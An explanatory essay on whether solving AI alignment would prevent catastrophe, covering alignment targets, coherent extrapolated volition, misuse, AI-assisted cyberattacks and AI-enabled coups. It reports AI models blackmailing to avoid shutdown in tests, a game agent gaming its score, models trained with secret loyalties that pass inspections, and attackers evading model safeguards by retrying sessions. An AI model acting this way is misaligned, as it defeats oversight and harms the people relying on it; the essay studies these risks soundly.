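# Would solving AI alignment be enough to avoid catastrophe?

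## What solving alignment would mean

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems match a stated target, such as their operators' intentions or a set of moral values. A system is aligned when both its aims and its behaviour fit the target, and misaligned otherwise. Concern about misaligned machines predates the term. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that thinking machines might one day take control, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. The researchers who first used it were thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

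Nobody has solved alignment as of December 2026, so the question of whether solving it would be enough to avoid catastrophe is hypothetical. Catastrophe here means mass death or the lasting loss of humanity's control over its future. Some people think aligned AI would solve the remaining problems. Others fear the people who would control it, expect humans to lose influence even if every AI obeys, or think that individually safe systems can be dangerous together. Much of this disagreement arises because people have different targets in mind when they say "aligned" and may use "solved" for anything from a result in one laboratory to a settled state of the whole world.

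### Aligned with what?

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a narrow and influential definition, under which an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who does their honest best for an employer. The assistant may misread a request or overlook a side effect and still count as aligned. An assistant who buys apples, believing the employer likes them, is still aligned if the employer prefers oranges. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property intent alignment.

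Christiano allows that an aligned AI could mistakenly build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, so even a well-meaning system could have misaligned successors. He also treats what H, the human operator, ought to want as a separate problem that is less urgent and probably needs quite different techniques. An intent-aligned AI used by a murderer would try to help with the murder. Cotra argues in *“Aligned” shouldn't be a synonym for “good”* that perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which is not enough to make AI good for the world.

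Intent is one of several possible targets for alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) considers six and finds a fault in each. The simplest is following instructions, which fails when the AI takes them too literally. Gabriel illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Similarly, an AI agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. An AI that grasps the intention behind an instruction avoids this problem, but people can intend foolish or cruel things.

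An AI that inferred people's preferences from their behaviour and acted on them could serve people badly. Many different sets of preferences fit any given behaviour, everyday choices reveal little about what people would want in an emergency, and addicts choose what harms them. People who have had few chances in life also learn to want less than they deserve. Using the preferences that a person would have if rational and well informed corrects some of these errors, but a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody.

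An AI that served a person's objective interests, such as health, security and social ties, would not help with self-harm. But stealing can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel therefore concludes that AI should be aligned with values, meaning that it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Developers can only give a machine somebody's beliefs about morality, so someone has to decide whose beliefs to use, and by what procedure. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral outlooks could each endorse on reflection.

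Value alignment, in which the AI acts on good values, differs from intent alignment when an operator wants something harmful. Suppose a head of government asks for a plan to cancel an election and arrest the opposition. An intent-aligned AI tries to produce a plan that works, while a value-aligned AI declines, however the ruler words the request. This protects the public against the operator, but it also creates a risk. If the developers got the values wrong, the refusals will be wrong too, and an AI that can override its operators for good reasons can also do so for bad ones. No system can be both fully intent-aligned and fully value-aligned, because some operator will eventually want something harmful.

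Engineers may not be able to postpone the choice of values, either. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that they can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That method suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, as utilitarianism does with happiness, better than theories built on rights that nobody may trade away.

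Jha and colleagues also ask what has to match the target. Engineers who want a model to carry out its tasks reliably look at its measurable behaviour. Critics who worry about social effects look at the model in use among real people. Researchers who fear an AI takeover look at what a future system would steer the world towards. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, but leaves its users addicted succeeds by the engineers' standard and fails by the social critics'. The aims can also conflict. Training that reduces a chatbot's false statements spares its users some misinformation, but the added competence might help a misaligned system scheme against its overseers. Jha and colleagues argue for this conflict on conceptual grounds and do not measure its size, but it is enough to make a claim to have solved alignment incomplete unless it specifies what has been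 aligned.

Most of the argument over whether alignment would be enough is about intent alignment. This is partly because companies can sell an AI that does what customers ask, and because it is easier to collect training examples of a well-written email than of a just society.

### Four meanings of "solved"

Even if everyone agreed on intent alignment as the target, "solved" could mean four different things. It might mean only that someone knows a method for building powerful AI that tries to do what its operator wants, but the method protects nobody until someone uses it. It might mean that the leading developer uses the method on its own most capable systems. A much more demanding meaning is that everyone able to build dangerous AI uses it, including developers who are careless, secretive or late to the field. The fourth meaning adds that the method keeps working on each new generation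 of more powerful systems.

The table sets out which dangers each state would remove, on the generous assumption that aligned systems also make no disastrous mistakes.

| State of the world | The leader's AI turns on its operators | Another developer's AI does so | A later, stronger AI does so | People do harm with AI that obeys them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method exists | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
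| The leading developer uses it | Gone | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Everyone able to build dangerous AI uses it | Gone | Gone | Remains | Remains |
| Everyone uses it and it keeps working | Gone | Gone | Gone | Remains |

Solving alignment in the sense of making AI systems obedient would not prevent people from deliberately misusing them, for example to engineer an epidemic or to help a small group seize a state. Giving AI systems good values could reduce these dangers, but only if every powerful system had such values. A single obedient system controlled by someone willing to misuse it might be enough to bring the danger back.

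*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, proposes a definition based on two goals. The first is to avoid "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. In Carlsmith's terms, people can avoid the alignment problem by never building superintelligent agents, or handle it by building them and using them only for the limited tasks where that is safe. They solve it if they build such agents, can safely use their main abilities, and have not lost control.

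Carlsmith acknowledges that this is a modest standard. One developer could meet it and disaster could still follow soon after, because a rogue AI was already loose, the developer held too small a share of the world's power, or the safe approach was too slow to keep up in a race. The standard also requires only access to the benefits, not good use of them, so a totalitarian regime that put its well-behaved superintelligence to terrible use would still have solved the problem in Carlsmith's sense.

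Carlsmith considers three stricter standards but does not require them. "Safety at all scales" would mean being able to continue safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build. "Fully competitive safety" would mean doing this without falling behind even the most reckless rival, and "permanent safety" would mean being secure from loss of control forever. He settles for less because people who had solved the modest problem could ask a safe superintelligence for help with the harder ones, and might learn from it that going further is too dangerous. This is a good reason to want the modest solution, but it depends on the people who have the solution using it that way.

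### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result by itself. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it is not sufficient, because a car with a full tank won't start if its battery is flat. Draining the tank is sufficient to keep the car from running but not necessary, because a flat battery would also stop it. The claim that solving alignment would be enough to avoid catastrophe is a claim of sufficiency. People can easily mistake the weaker claim, that solving alignment is necessary, for this one.

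The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem. It now holds that researchers are not on track to solve the problem before companies build smarter-than-human AI, and it sees no sensible course except a complete halt to the building of AI "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which criticises the idea of a once-and-for-all solution, the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann takes this to mean that development could then safely resume. On its face, MIRI's statement makes solving alignment a necessary condition for resuming development, but does not say that it would be enough to make development safe.

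Still, the reading is natural, because naming a single condition for lifting a ban suggests that nothing else stands in the way. A parliament that wrote MIRI's sentence into law would presumably lift the ban once researchers met the condition, but it is unclear when that would be. If one laboratory had found a method, lifting the ban would free its rivals to build without using it. MIRI does not seem to expect a technical result to make political action unnecessary, since its governance team has drafted an international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence.

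The forum essay *Is AI Alignment Enough?* argues that AI alignment alone is not sufficient for safety, and that "human alignment", an agreement among humans not to build dangerous AI, is both necessary and sufficient. Safety here means that whenever people give an AI a "pivotal" task, an engineering feat beyond human ability, the chance that it kills a billion or more people stays below one half. The essay takes this figure from a minimal definition of alignment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

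The essay argues that if one laboratory achieved aligned AI today, others that do not care about alignment would carry on until one of them built a lethal system, so the method would have saved nobody. Yudkowsky's answer is to have the aligned AI stop them, for instance by burning all the GPUs (the chips that run AI). The essay replies that this is human alignment by force. If people instead agreed but had no method, it argues, nobody would build a potentially lethal system until someone could prove it aligned, which may never happen, and the billion people would live.

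The first half of this claim is correct but limited, and it describes the gap in the table between one developer using a method and every developer using it. The second half depends more on how its terms are defined. Agreement is sufficient because the author counts humanity as aligned only if it actually refrains from building, so a treaty that someone broke would not qualify. Agreement is also necessary almost by definition, because if every laboratory adopted a convenient method out of self-interest, without a treaty, that would presumably count as human alignment too.

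The threshold is also a problem because it applies to each task separately. If the risk per task is just under one half, the chance of getting through five independent tasks safely is about 3 per cent. For AI systems that run all the time, *Is AI Alignment Enough?* sets an admittedly arbitrary ceiling of a 1 per cent chance per year of a billion deaths. If the risk stayed at that ceiling for a century, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 63 per cent. So an agreement could meet the essay's goals and still fail to avert catastrophe.

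The author, who was born in the former Soviet Union, warns that worldwide agreement at the necessary speed could easily turn out worse than extinction. Such agreement may be enough to prevent one catastrophe but help to cause another.

### When "aligned" means "good"

Defining aligned AI as AI that leads to good outcomes makes alignment sufficient to avoid catastrophe, but only by definition, and it gives an engineer nothing to build or test. If two states went to war with armies of perfectly obedient drones, someone using this definition could always say afterwards that the drones had not been aligned. Großmann similarly objects that misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure when people infer it from outcomes.

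Value alignment need not be defined as whatever prevents catastrophe. Developers can specify an AI's values in advance and, at least in principle, check whether it acts on them. An AI with excellent values might still fail to prevent catastrophe, because it could be mistaken or outnumbered, or people could ignore its advice.

Some participants in online debates about alignment resist drawing a sharp line between doing what people want and doing good. If a company asks a superhuman AI to increase its advertising revenue, the AI needs to understand that the company does not want the planet covered in ad servers, or its own directors manipulated into approving whatever the AI does. They argue that an AI that understands all this already grasps most of what humans mean by good, so getting it to do good would take little more. Their opponents answer that the AI needs to know what its operators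 would object to, and can know this while helping them do things that only outsiders object to, such as selling customers' private information. The opponents seem to have the stronger argument on whether solving alignment would be enough. An AI may understand goodness thoroughly and still work for whoever gives the orders, and the danger in the right-hand column of the table comes from things that operators do want.

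Participants in one forum exchange unintentionally conflated the two meanings. The opening essay described three problems that would remain even with perfect intent alignment. The coordination problem is that the advantage of being first pushes developers to rush, so they may fail to apply even a known alignment method properly. The power problem is that whoever first commands advanced AI could gain permanent military, economic or political dominance. The economic problem is that once AI generates all the wealth, ordinary people have no leverage to ensure good treatment.

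A critic in the comments thought that alignment itself would solve the problems of coordination and economics. The critic argued that a company with a working alignment method would surely use it, because failing to do so would destroy the company along with everyone else. The critic also argued that if AI were aligned with human values, people would not need to keep control of the economy, because the AI would run it for their benefit. The essay's author replied that the argument about the company's survival does not hold for value alignment, and the critic conceded having used "alignment" in two senses.

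Suppose "aligned" means intent-aligned throughout. The company then has a motive to apply the method, provided its managers believe in the danger, because an AI that ignores its operators threatens them too. But the resulting AI works for the company, and everyone else's livelihood depends on what the company chooses to do. If "aligned" means value-aligned throughout, the economic reply works, but the company loses its motive, because managers who built an AI devoted to their own interests would survive and might do very well.

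The critic then restated the case using intent alignment alone. In this version, the economic problem becomes part of the power problem, because the winners of the race control the AI that controls the economy. The critic hoped that they would set up an online council where everyone could vote on what the AI should do. Or they might use their obedient AI to build a value-aligned one and hand the world over to it once they were confident in it. This is coherent, but the outcome depends on both alignment and the winners' willingness to share or give up control, which no method for making AI obedient can secure.

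## The view that aligned AI would solve the remaining problems

The hope that a well-built machine would solve humanity's other problems is older than the field of alignment. I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote this line usually leave out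 the end of the sentence, where Good requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He later came to expect extinction instead of survival, according to You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to solve, or at least help with, almost every problem people face, including disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also thought it could protect people from other inventions. He was particularly worried about advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule and which people might use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the arrival of both technologies, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could remove the danger from nanotechnology. Bostrom concluded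 that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 30 per cent risk. Building superintelligence first carries a total risk of 30 per cent, and building it second carries 44 per cent. But Bostrom's argument leaves out what researchers could do with the extra years. If they could cut the risk from superintelligence to below 12.5 per cent, waiting would be safer. Solving alignment would strengthen the case for speed by removing much of the 30 per cent risk. Some would remain, because Bostrom also counts the risk that the creators build a superintelligence that serves only themselves.

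In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky argued that humanity cannot survive for long at its present level of competence. Even a one in a thousand risk of extinction per year leaves a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Human institutions have rarely reduced such risks to near zero, and the Cuban Missile Crisis was a near miss. Yudkowsky therefore saw smarter-than-human intelligence as "the way to close the window of vulnerability", though also as probably the most dangerous single risk. He expected success with "Friendly AI", his name for AI with good aims, to help with nearly every other problem, and like Bostrom he wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology. But he did not want faster computers, because they make it easier to build AI without making it easier to build a friendly one.

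### The argument in four premises

Put together, these writings suggest an argument with four premises:

1. An aligned superintelligence could find a way to prevent every other catastrophe.
2. It would try to, because it cared about people or because its operators told it to.
3. It would succeed before another catastrophe struck.
4. Nobody could stop it.

If all of these are true, solving alignment is enough.

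Whether the AI could find solutions depends on its ability, so it matters little whether it is value-aligned or intent-aligned. Yudkowsky expected a friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology to solve any problem that could be solved by moving atoms or thinking creatively. Such problems plausibly include a pandemic, which a superintelligence might end with a vaccine. A war over territory that two states both want is harder to resolve. The AI might invent a bargain that neither state had thought of, but if no bargain satisfies both, it can keep the peace only by overruling at least one of them.

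Value alignment matters most to whether the AI would try to solve the remaining problems. A value-aligned superintelligence would work to prevent an epidemic without being asked, while an intent-aligned one would do so only if its operators wanted it to. Bostrom recognized this difficulty and called for a superintelligence with "philanthropic values" that would give all humans a significant share of its help.

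Trying to give AI good values may be riskier, though. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers should instead aim for AI that follows instructions in safe ways. A small flaw in an AI's values could be disastrous if the AI pursued them extremely hard over the long term, while a system that follows instructions leaves more room for error. If that is right, the safer approach also leaves operators to decide what the AI works on.

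Whether the AI would act in time depends on how fast it works and on whether one of the other dangers causes a catastrophe before the AI exists, which is possible. The answer does not depend on which of the two kinds of alignment the AI has.

The claim that nobody could stop the AI rests on what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect. If the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence improves so quickly that no rival can catch it, then only one careful group has to build a friendly AI, as long as it does so before anyone else builds a worse one. The friendly AI would then stop reckless developers. A working alignment method would therefore protect everyone even if only the leading developer used it, which would not be true if rivals were evenly matched.

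Yudkowsky thought AI's intelligence would most likely increase in sudden jumps. Progress has looked more gradual to Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he described the transition from existing models to automated researchers as "pretty continuous". He also warned that progress might become much faster as AI took over more of the research. One developer could therefore still gain a decisive lead, but if several reach each stage within a few months of one another, none of them will have an AI that nobody can stop.

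The argument depends on the AI being unstoppable, which is reassuring only if the AI is value-aligned. If it is intent-aligned, nobody can stop its operators either, so everyone else's safety depends on a few people.

The argument also assumes that the AI stays aligned. Bostrom expects this because an agent judges every option by its current goals. Someone who cares about you would refuse a pill that would make them want to hurt you, and a friendly superintelligence would refuse to rewrite itself into an unfriendly one. This reasoning rules out deliberate changes to the AI's goals but not accidental ones. Bostrom also limits it to an AI with a clearly identified top goal, which is the kind he recommends building. Developers today train language models on examples and rewards and do not write a top goal into them, so it is uncertain how far the reasoning applies to those models' successors.

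### Coherent extrapolated volition

A value-aligned superintelligence has to get its values from somewhere, but people disagree about what is good. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes they would share. A person's volition, in this sense, can differ from what they ask for. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would not help him.

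Extrapolation can also correct people's motives. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve has to be stopped from hurting others. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that he actually hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would conclude that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

The AI would do this for everyone alive, including how people would influence one another as they matured, and would look for agreement. It would consider the strength and clarity of preferences rather than take a majority vote, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing it about. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description on the alignment reference site Arbital,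 gives the example that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the first and not interfere with the second.

Yudkowsky revised the proposal within two days of writing it. He had treated it as both a way to find out what humanity wants and a description of a pleasant world, and decided that only the first was its purpose. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured some other arrangement, the AI would replace itself with that, or shut down.

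Advocates expect this procedure to settle disputes over power because it gives its programmers no more say than anyone else. Arbital compares the situation to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's number, but both might accept one that works out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, political opponents might accept an AI that extrapolates everybody's wishes, provided they agree to it before they know the results.

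The procedure also guards against moral error. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence around their own values, they might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had to live with that. An AI that extrapolated the Greeks' wishes would have looked for the point at which they would change their minds. Yudkowsky writes that if people would predictably and strongly object to the rules later, the rules change now.

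A similar answer applies to the fear that life would lose its meaning once AI did everything better than people. If people would hate such a life on reflection, the AI would not give it to them. Yudkowsky imagined the AI setting a few simple background rules and leaving people to decide the details of their own lives.

But combining everyone's wishes is difficult, and some methods give disproportionate power to people with unusual preferences. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines a hypothetical AI that scores every option by how much each person likes it, rescales each person's scores to have the same variance, and picks the option with the highest total. If there are a million options and Ann likes half of them, rescaling puts those 2 points above the ones she dislikes. Bob cares about only one option, which rescaling puts about 1,000 points above the others, so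 he can outvote nearly 500 people like Ann.

Yudkowsky conceded a related problem in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, crediting the observation to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that people's extrapolated selves bargain over the future, and that a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. One person in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else, and everyone else would create a heaven. If an ordinary person values heaven at 1 and hell at −100, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the one per cent could demand the whole future in return for not making a hell. Yudkowsky agreed that the bargaining should not start from a random dictator, and doubted that unaided humans should try to implement the proposal.

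Arbital also considers the possibility that 90 per cent of people would, even after full reflection, want to own artificial beings as slaves. It suggests a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. This might prevent the slavery, but it gives the contributors a power that the rest of humanity lacks, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

If these problems have solutions, coherent extrapolated volition would greatly strengthen the case that solving alignment is enough. But Arbital describes it as far too difficult for a first superintelligence, and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks and building the more ambitious AI once the immediate danger has passed. This plan depends on the people in charge of the first AI keeping their promise to build the second.

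### From obedient AI to good AI

Some recent defenders of this view think it would be fairly easy to get from obedient AI to good AI. One commenter on an alignment forum suggested that if AI followed instructions, somebody could simply tell it to do the right thing. The world would then need a coalition willing to give that instruction, instead of one that told its AI to make its members into gods.

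Another forum participant gave a fuller version of this view in reply to an essay arguing that alignment was going well and that people should start thinking about what came next. The essay listed problems that might remain, including factory farming, bioterrorism and the loss of meaningful work. The participant replied that most of them would solve themselves. On this argument, people want an AI that serves the wishes they would endorse after learning the facts and reflecting, rather than just their passing wishes, and an intent-aligned superintelligence should be able to work out how to build it.

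The essay's author objected that most people seem content with factory farming. The defender answered that if people would reject factory farming on reflection, an AI acting on their considered wishes would end it. If they would still accept it, the defender said, people who care about animals have a political disagreement with everyone else and have to make sure their values count for enough when the AI decides.

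This is a good answer to the charge that aligned AI would preserve people's mistakes, but it means giving up the claim that alignment is enough. The defender thought that people should now concentrate on whose values the AI would serve, and recommended security against tampering at AI companies, openness about how companies want their models to behave, and eventually democratic control. These are political measures, and several would have to be in place before anyone had a superintelligence to ask for help. It is also doubtful that people want an AI to serve their considered wishes. The essay points out that many people won't want to change at all, and a dictator who suspected that reflection would make him give up power might avoid asking for it.

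### Safe deployment and superhuman advice

A more modest argument appeared in another forum discussion, where somebody worried that aligned AI could help individuals develop technologies that destroy the world. A commenter expected that either misaligned AI would kill or disempower humanity, or people would align their AI systems and also solve the "deployment problem", which is how to use those systems so that nobody else unleashes a misaligned one. A world that has done both must already have stopped any single actor from causing a catastrophe, because otherwise one careless developer would have caused one.

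The argument is strongest if alignment is difficult and survival depends on strict control of everyone who could build dangerous AI. But the controls might be narrow. For example, inspectors who count AI chips in data centres would not notice someone ordering the ingredients for a virus. If alignment turns out to be cheap and easy, every developer may adopt it without any controls, and the world would then avoid misaligned AI but remain exposed to terrorists. The commenter acknowledged that people might avoid misaligned AI by sharing safe tools widely, and that the tools' filters against misuse might then be too weak. The argument also covers only single actors, so it does not show that the world would be safe from a war between great powers or from the coalition that enforces the controls.

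The other modest argument requires only intent alignment. A forum essay described a growing number of AI systems, each obeying its own operators and capable of improving itself. It raised the fear that someone would eventually order their AI to hide, grow stronger and seize control before anybody else did. A commenter replied that every operator would have a superhuman adviser. If an order would lead to disaster, an AI that cared about its operator's wishes would presumably warn them, and if the operators could all do better by cooperating, their advisers would tell them so.

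Accurate advice from an aligned AI could prevent many disasters. States have blundered into wars that left all of them worse off, and leaders with a reliable forecast might have backed down. An intent-aligned AI would have good reason to warn them, since hardly any ruler wants to be ruined. Advice helps less when the danger comes from the situation itself rather than from a misunderstanding of it. If whoever attacked first would win, and no agreement could be enforced, an honest adviser might recommend attacking. Superhuman AI might discover better ways to verify agreements, which would make peace the wiser choice, but then safety would depend on those agreements as well as on good advice. Rulers can also ignore accurate warnings.

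### Aligning an AI researcher first

Good hoped that the machine itself would tell people how to control it, and Leike has developed a modern version of this idea. He argues that humans need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They don't have to align a superintelligence directly, which may be extremely hard because it would be so much cleverer than they are. If humans could eventually have found out how to align a superintelligence, the AI they build can too, and they can check its work because it is in their own field.

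Leike's optimism draws on Anthropic's experience during 2025. In its automated audits, one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Models released in September and November did much better than those released in May. Anthropic also added training data to address misbehaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards this kind of misbehaviour fell to almost nothing in its tests. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code.

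In the same essay, Leike cautions that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team had also made little progress on training models for difficult tasks whose results are hard to judge, and alignment research is one of those tasks. As a partial workaround, he suggests having models repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

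A reader of the essay objected that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and repeating an experiment will not reveal an error of judgement that every copy shares. This seems a serious objection to relying on a single model, but using models from different developers and having humans check the most important results might reduce the problem.

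Even if the plan works perfectly, it only provides a way to align superintelligence. Leike does not claim that an aligned superintelligence would prevent wars or stop anyone from seizing power. He notes that the ease of steering models towards good behaviour has a "flip side", since it would also be easy to make an equally capable evil version of Claude. If an automated researcher perfected these methods, anyone who obtained its results could use them, including a general planning a coup.

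## The view that the people in command of obedient AI remain a danger

If AI systems do what their operators want, the remaining danger comes from operators who want something terrible. Some might use AI to kill as many people as they can, and others to take over a state or attack rivals they fear will attack first. Matuschak (2023), in *Aligned AI still poses terrible risk*, points out that an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist could still build a biological weapon. Alignment alone would prevent this only if every AI capable of it stayed under the complete control of somebody with good values, and Matuschak thinks it would be hard to stop AI from spreading beyond such people.

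### Misuse

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads as fast as measles, kills as often as Ebola and passes between people who have no symptoms. The cultist also wants help releasing it. An intent-aligned AI working for the cultist would do its best to provide both the virus and the help.

One such group was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Its attacks killed dozens of people, although, according to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in its possession to kill over four million. Nielsen worries that AI would give groups like this the competence they have mostly lacked.

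Suppose one person in ten million would release a world-ending virus if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.001. If AI gives the skill to a billion people, that number rises to 100. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of people with access to a capable and obedient system matters so much.

Whether anyone could make such a virus is uncertain. Nielsen notes that each of these properties already exists in some virus, and that in the 2000s researchers accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every vaccinated mouse. He uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for any cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Nobody knows of one yet. If none exists, misuse could still do enormous harm without causing a catastrophe on the scale considered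 here.

Nielsen thinks the best counterargument is that people would stop the cultist by other means. Governments could control the machines that make genetic material, companies could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the police would have AI too. He accepts that such measures will work well in the short term, as they have for thousands of earlier inventions, but doubts they will keep working if AI uncovers new dangers faster than institutions can adapt.

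Some evidence suggests that scientists can act before a danger arrives. Several biologists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, publicly gave up the work after concluding that immune systems might not recognise the bacteria. But only a small number of experts could have done that work, and they could talk to one another. If AI let amateurs do it, the experts' restraint would no longer be enough.

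The clearest recent evidence of misuse comes from computer crime. On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that software companies were by then fixing hundreds of flaws at a time, though experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

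The attackers used programs that security testers had designed for breaking into systems with the owner's permission. These programs direct an AI model through an attack. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined them with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

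Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked the AI to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes the AI had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker whose request is refused can start a new session and try again.

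On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments, police and other critical services. "Super intelligence" here refers to ordinary present-day AI, because a presidential order directs the agency to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

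People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents there were, so it is hard to tell how much damage the campaigns have done.

The NCSC's assessment is fairly reassuring. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, and so easier to detect. On this evidence, AI has made familiar crimes faster and cheaper to commit, and the remedy is mostly for organisations to adopt security measures that are years overdue.

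That judgement covers the attacks so far, and AI is improving quickly. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. Attackers with models like these may not need old weaknesses.

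Defenders can use the same models. Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

Dangerous tools also seem hard to withdraw once they are released. ARTEX, the attack program at the centre of the FBI's warning, was available on the code-sharing site GitHub until 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90 per cent of them first appeared after GitHub stopped hosting the program. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

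None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe, and defending computers successfully would not show that people could defend themselves against an engineered biological virus. A company can often repair its software within hours, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, and then somebody has to make billions of doses and persuade people to take them.

### How a small group could seize power

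Most people who want power would rather rule a country than destroy it, but they could still cause a catastrophe if their rule became permanent. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

People who hold this view point out that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

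Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. In one, a head of state or military commander openly replaces people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Each step might look sensible, since drones save soldiers' lives and an automated tax office costs less than one staffed by people. The danger depends on whether the systems obey the law and the normal chain of command or just one person.

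A senior person at an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests while serving that person's interests. If an army later used the model to run its robots, the robots might pass every inspection and then carry out a coup. If the company used the model to help build its successors, the model could pass its loyalty on to them.

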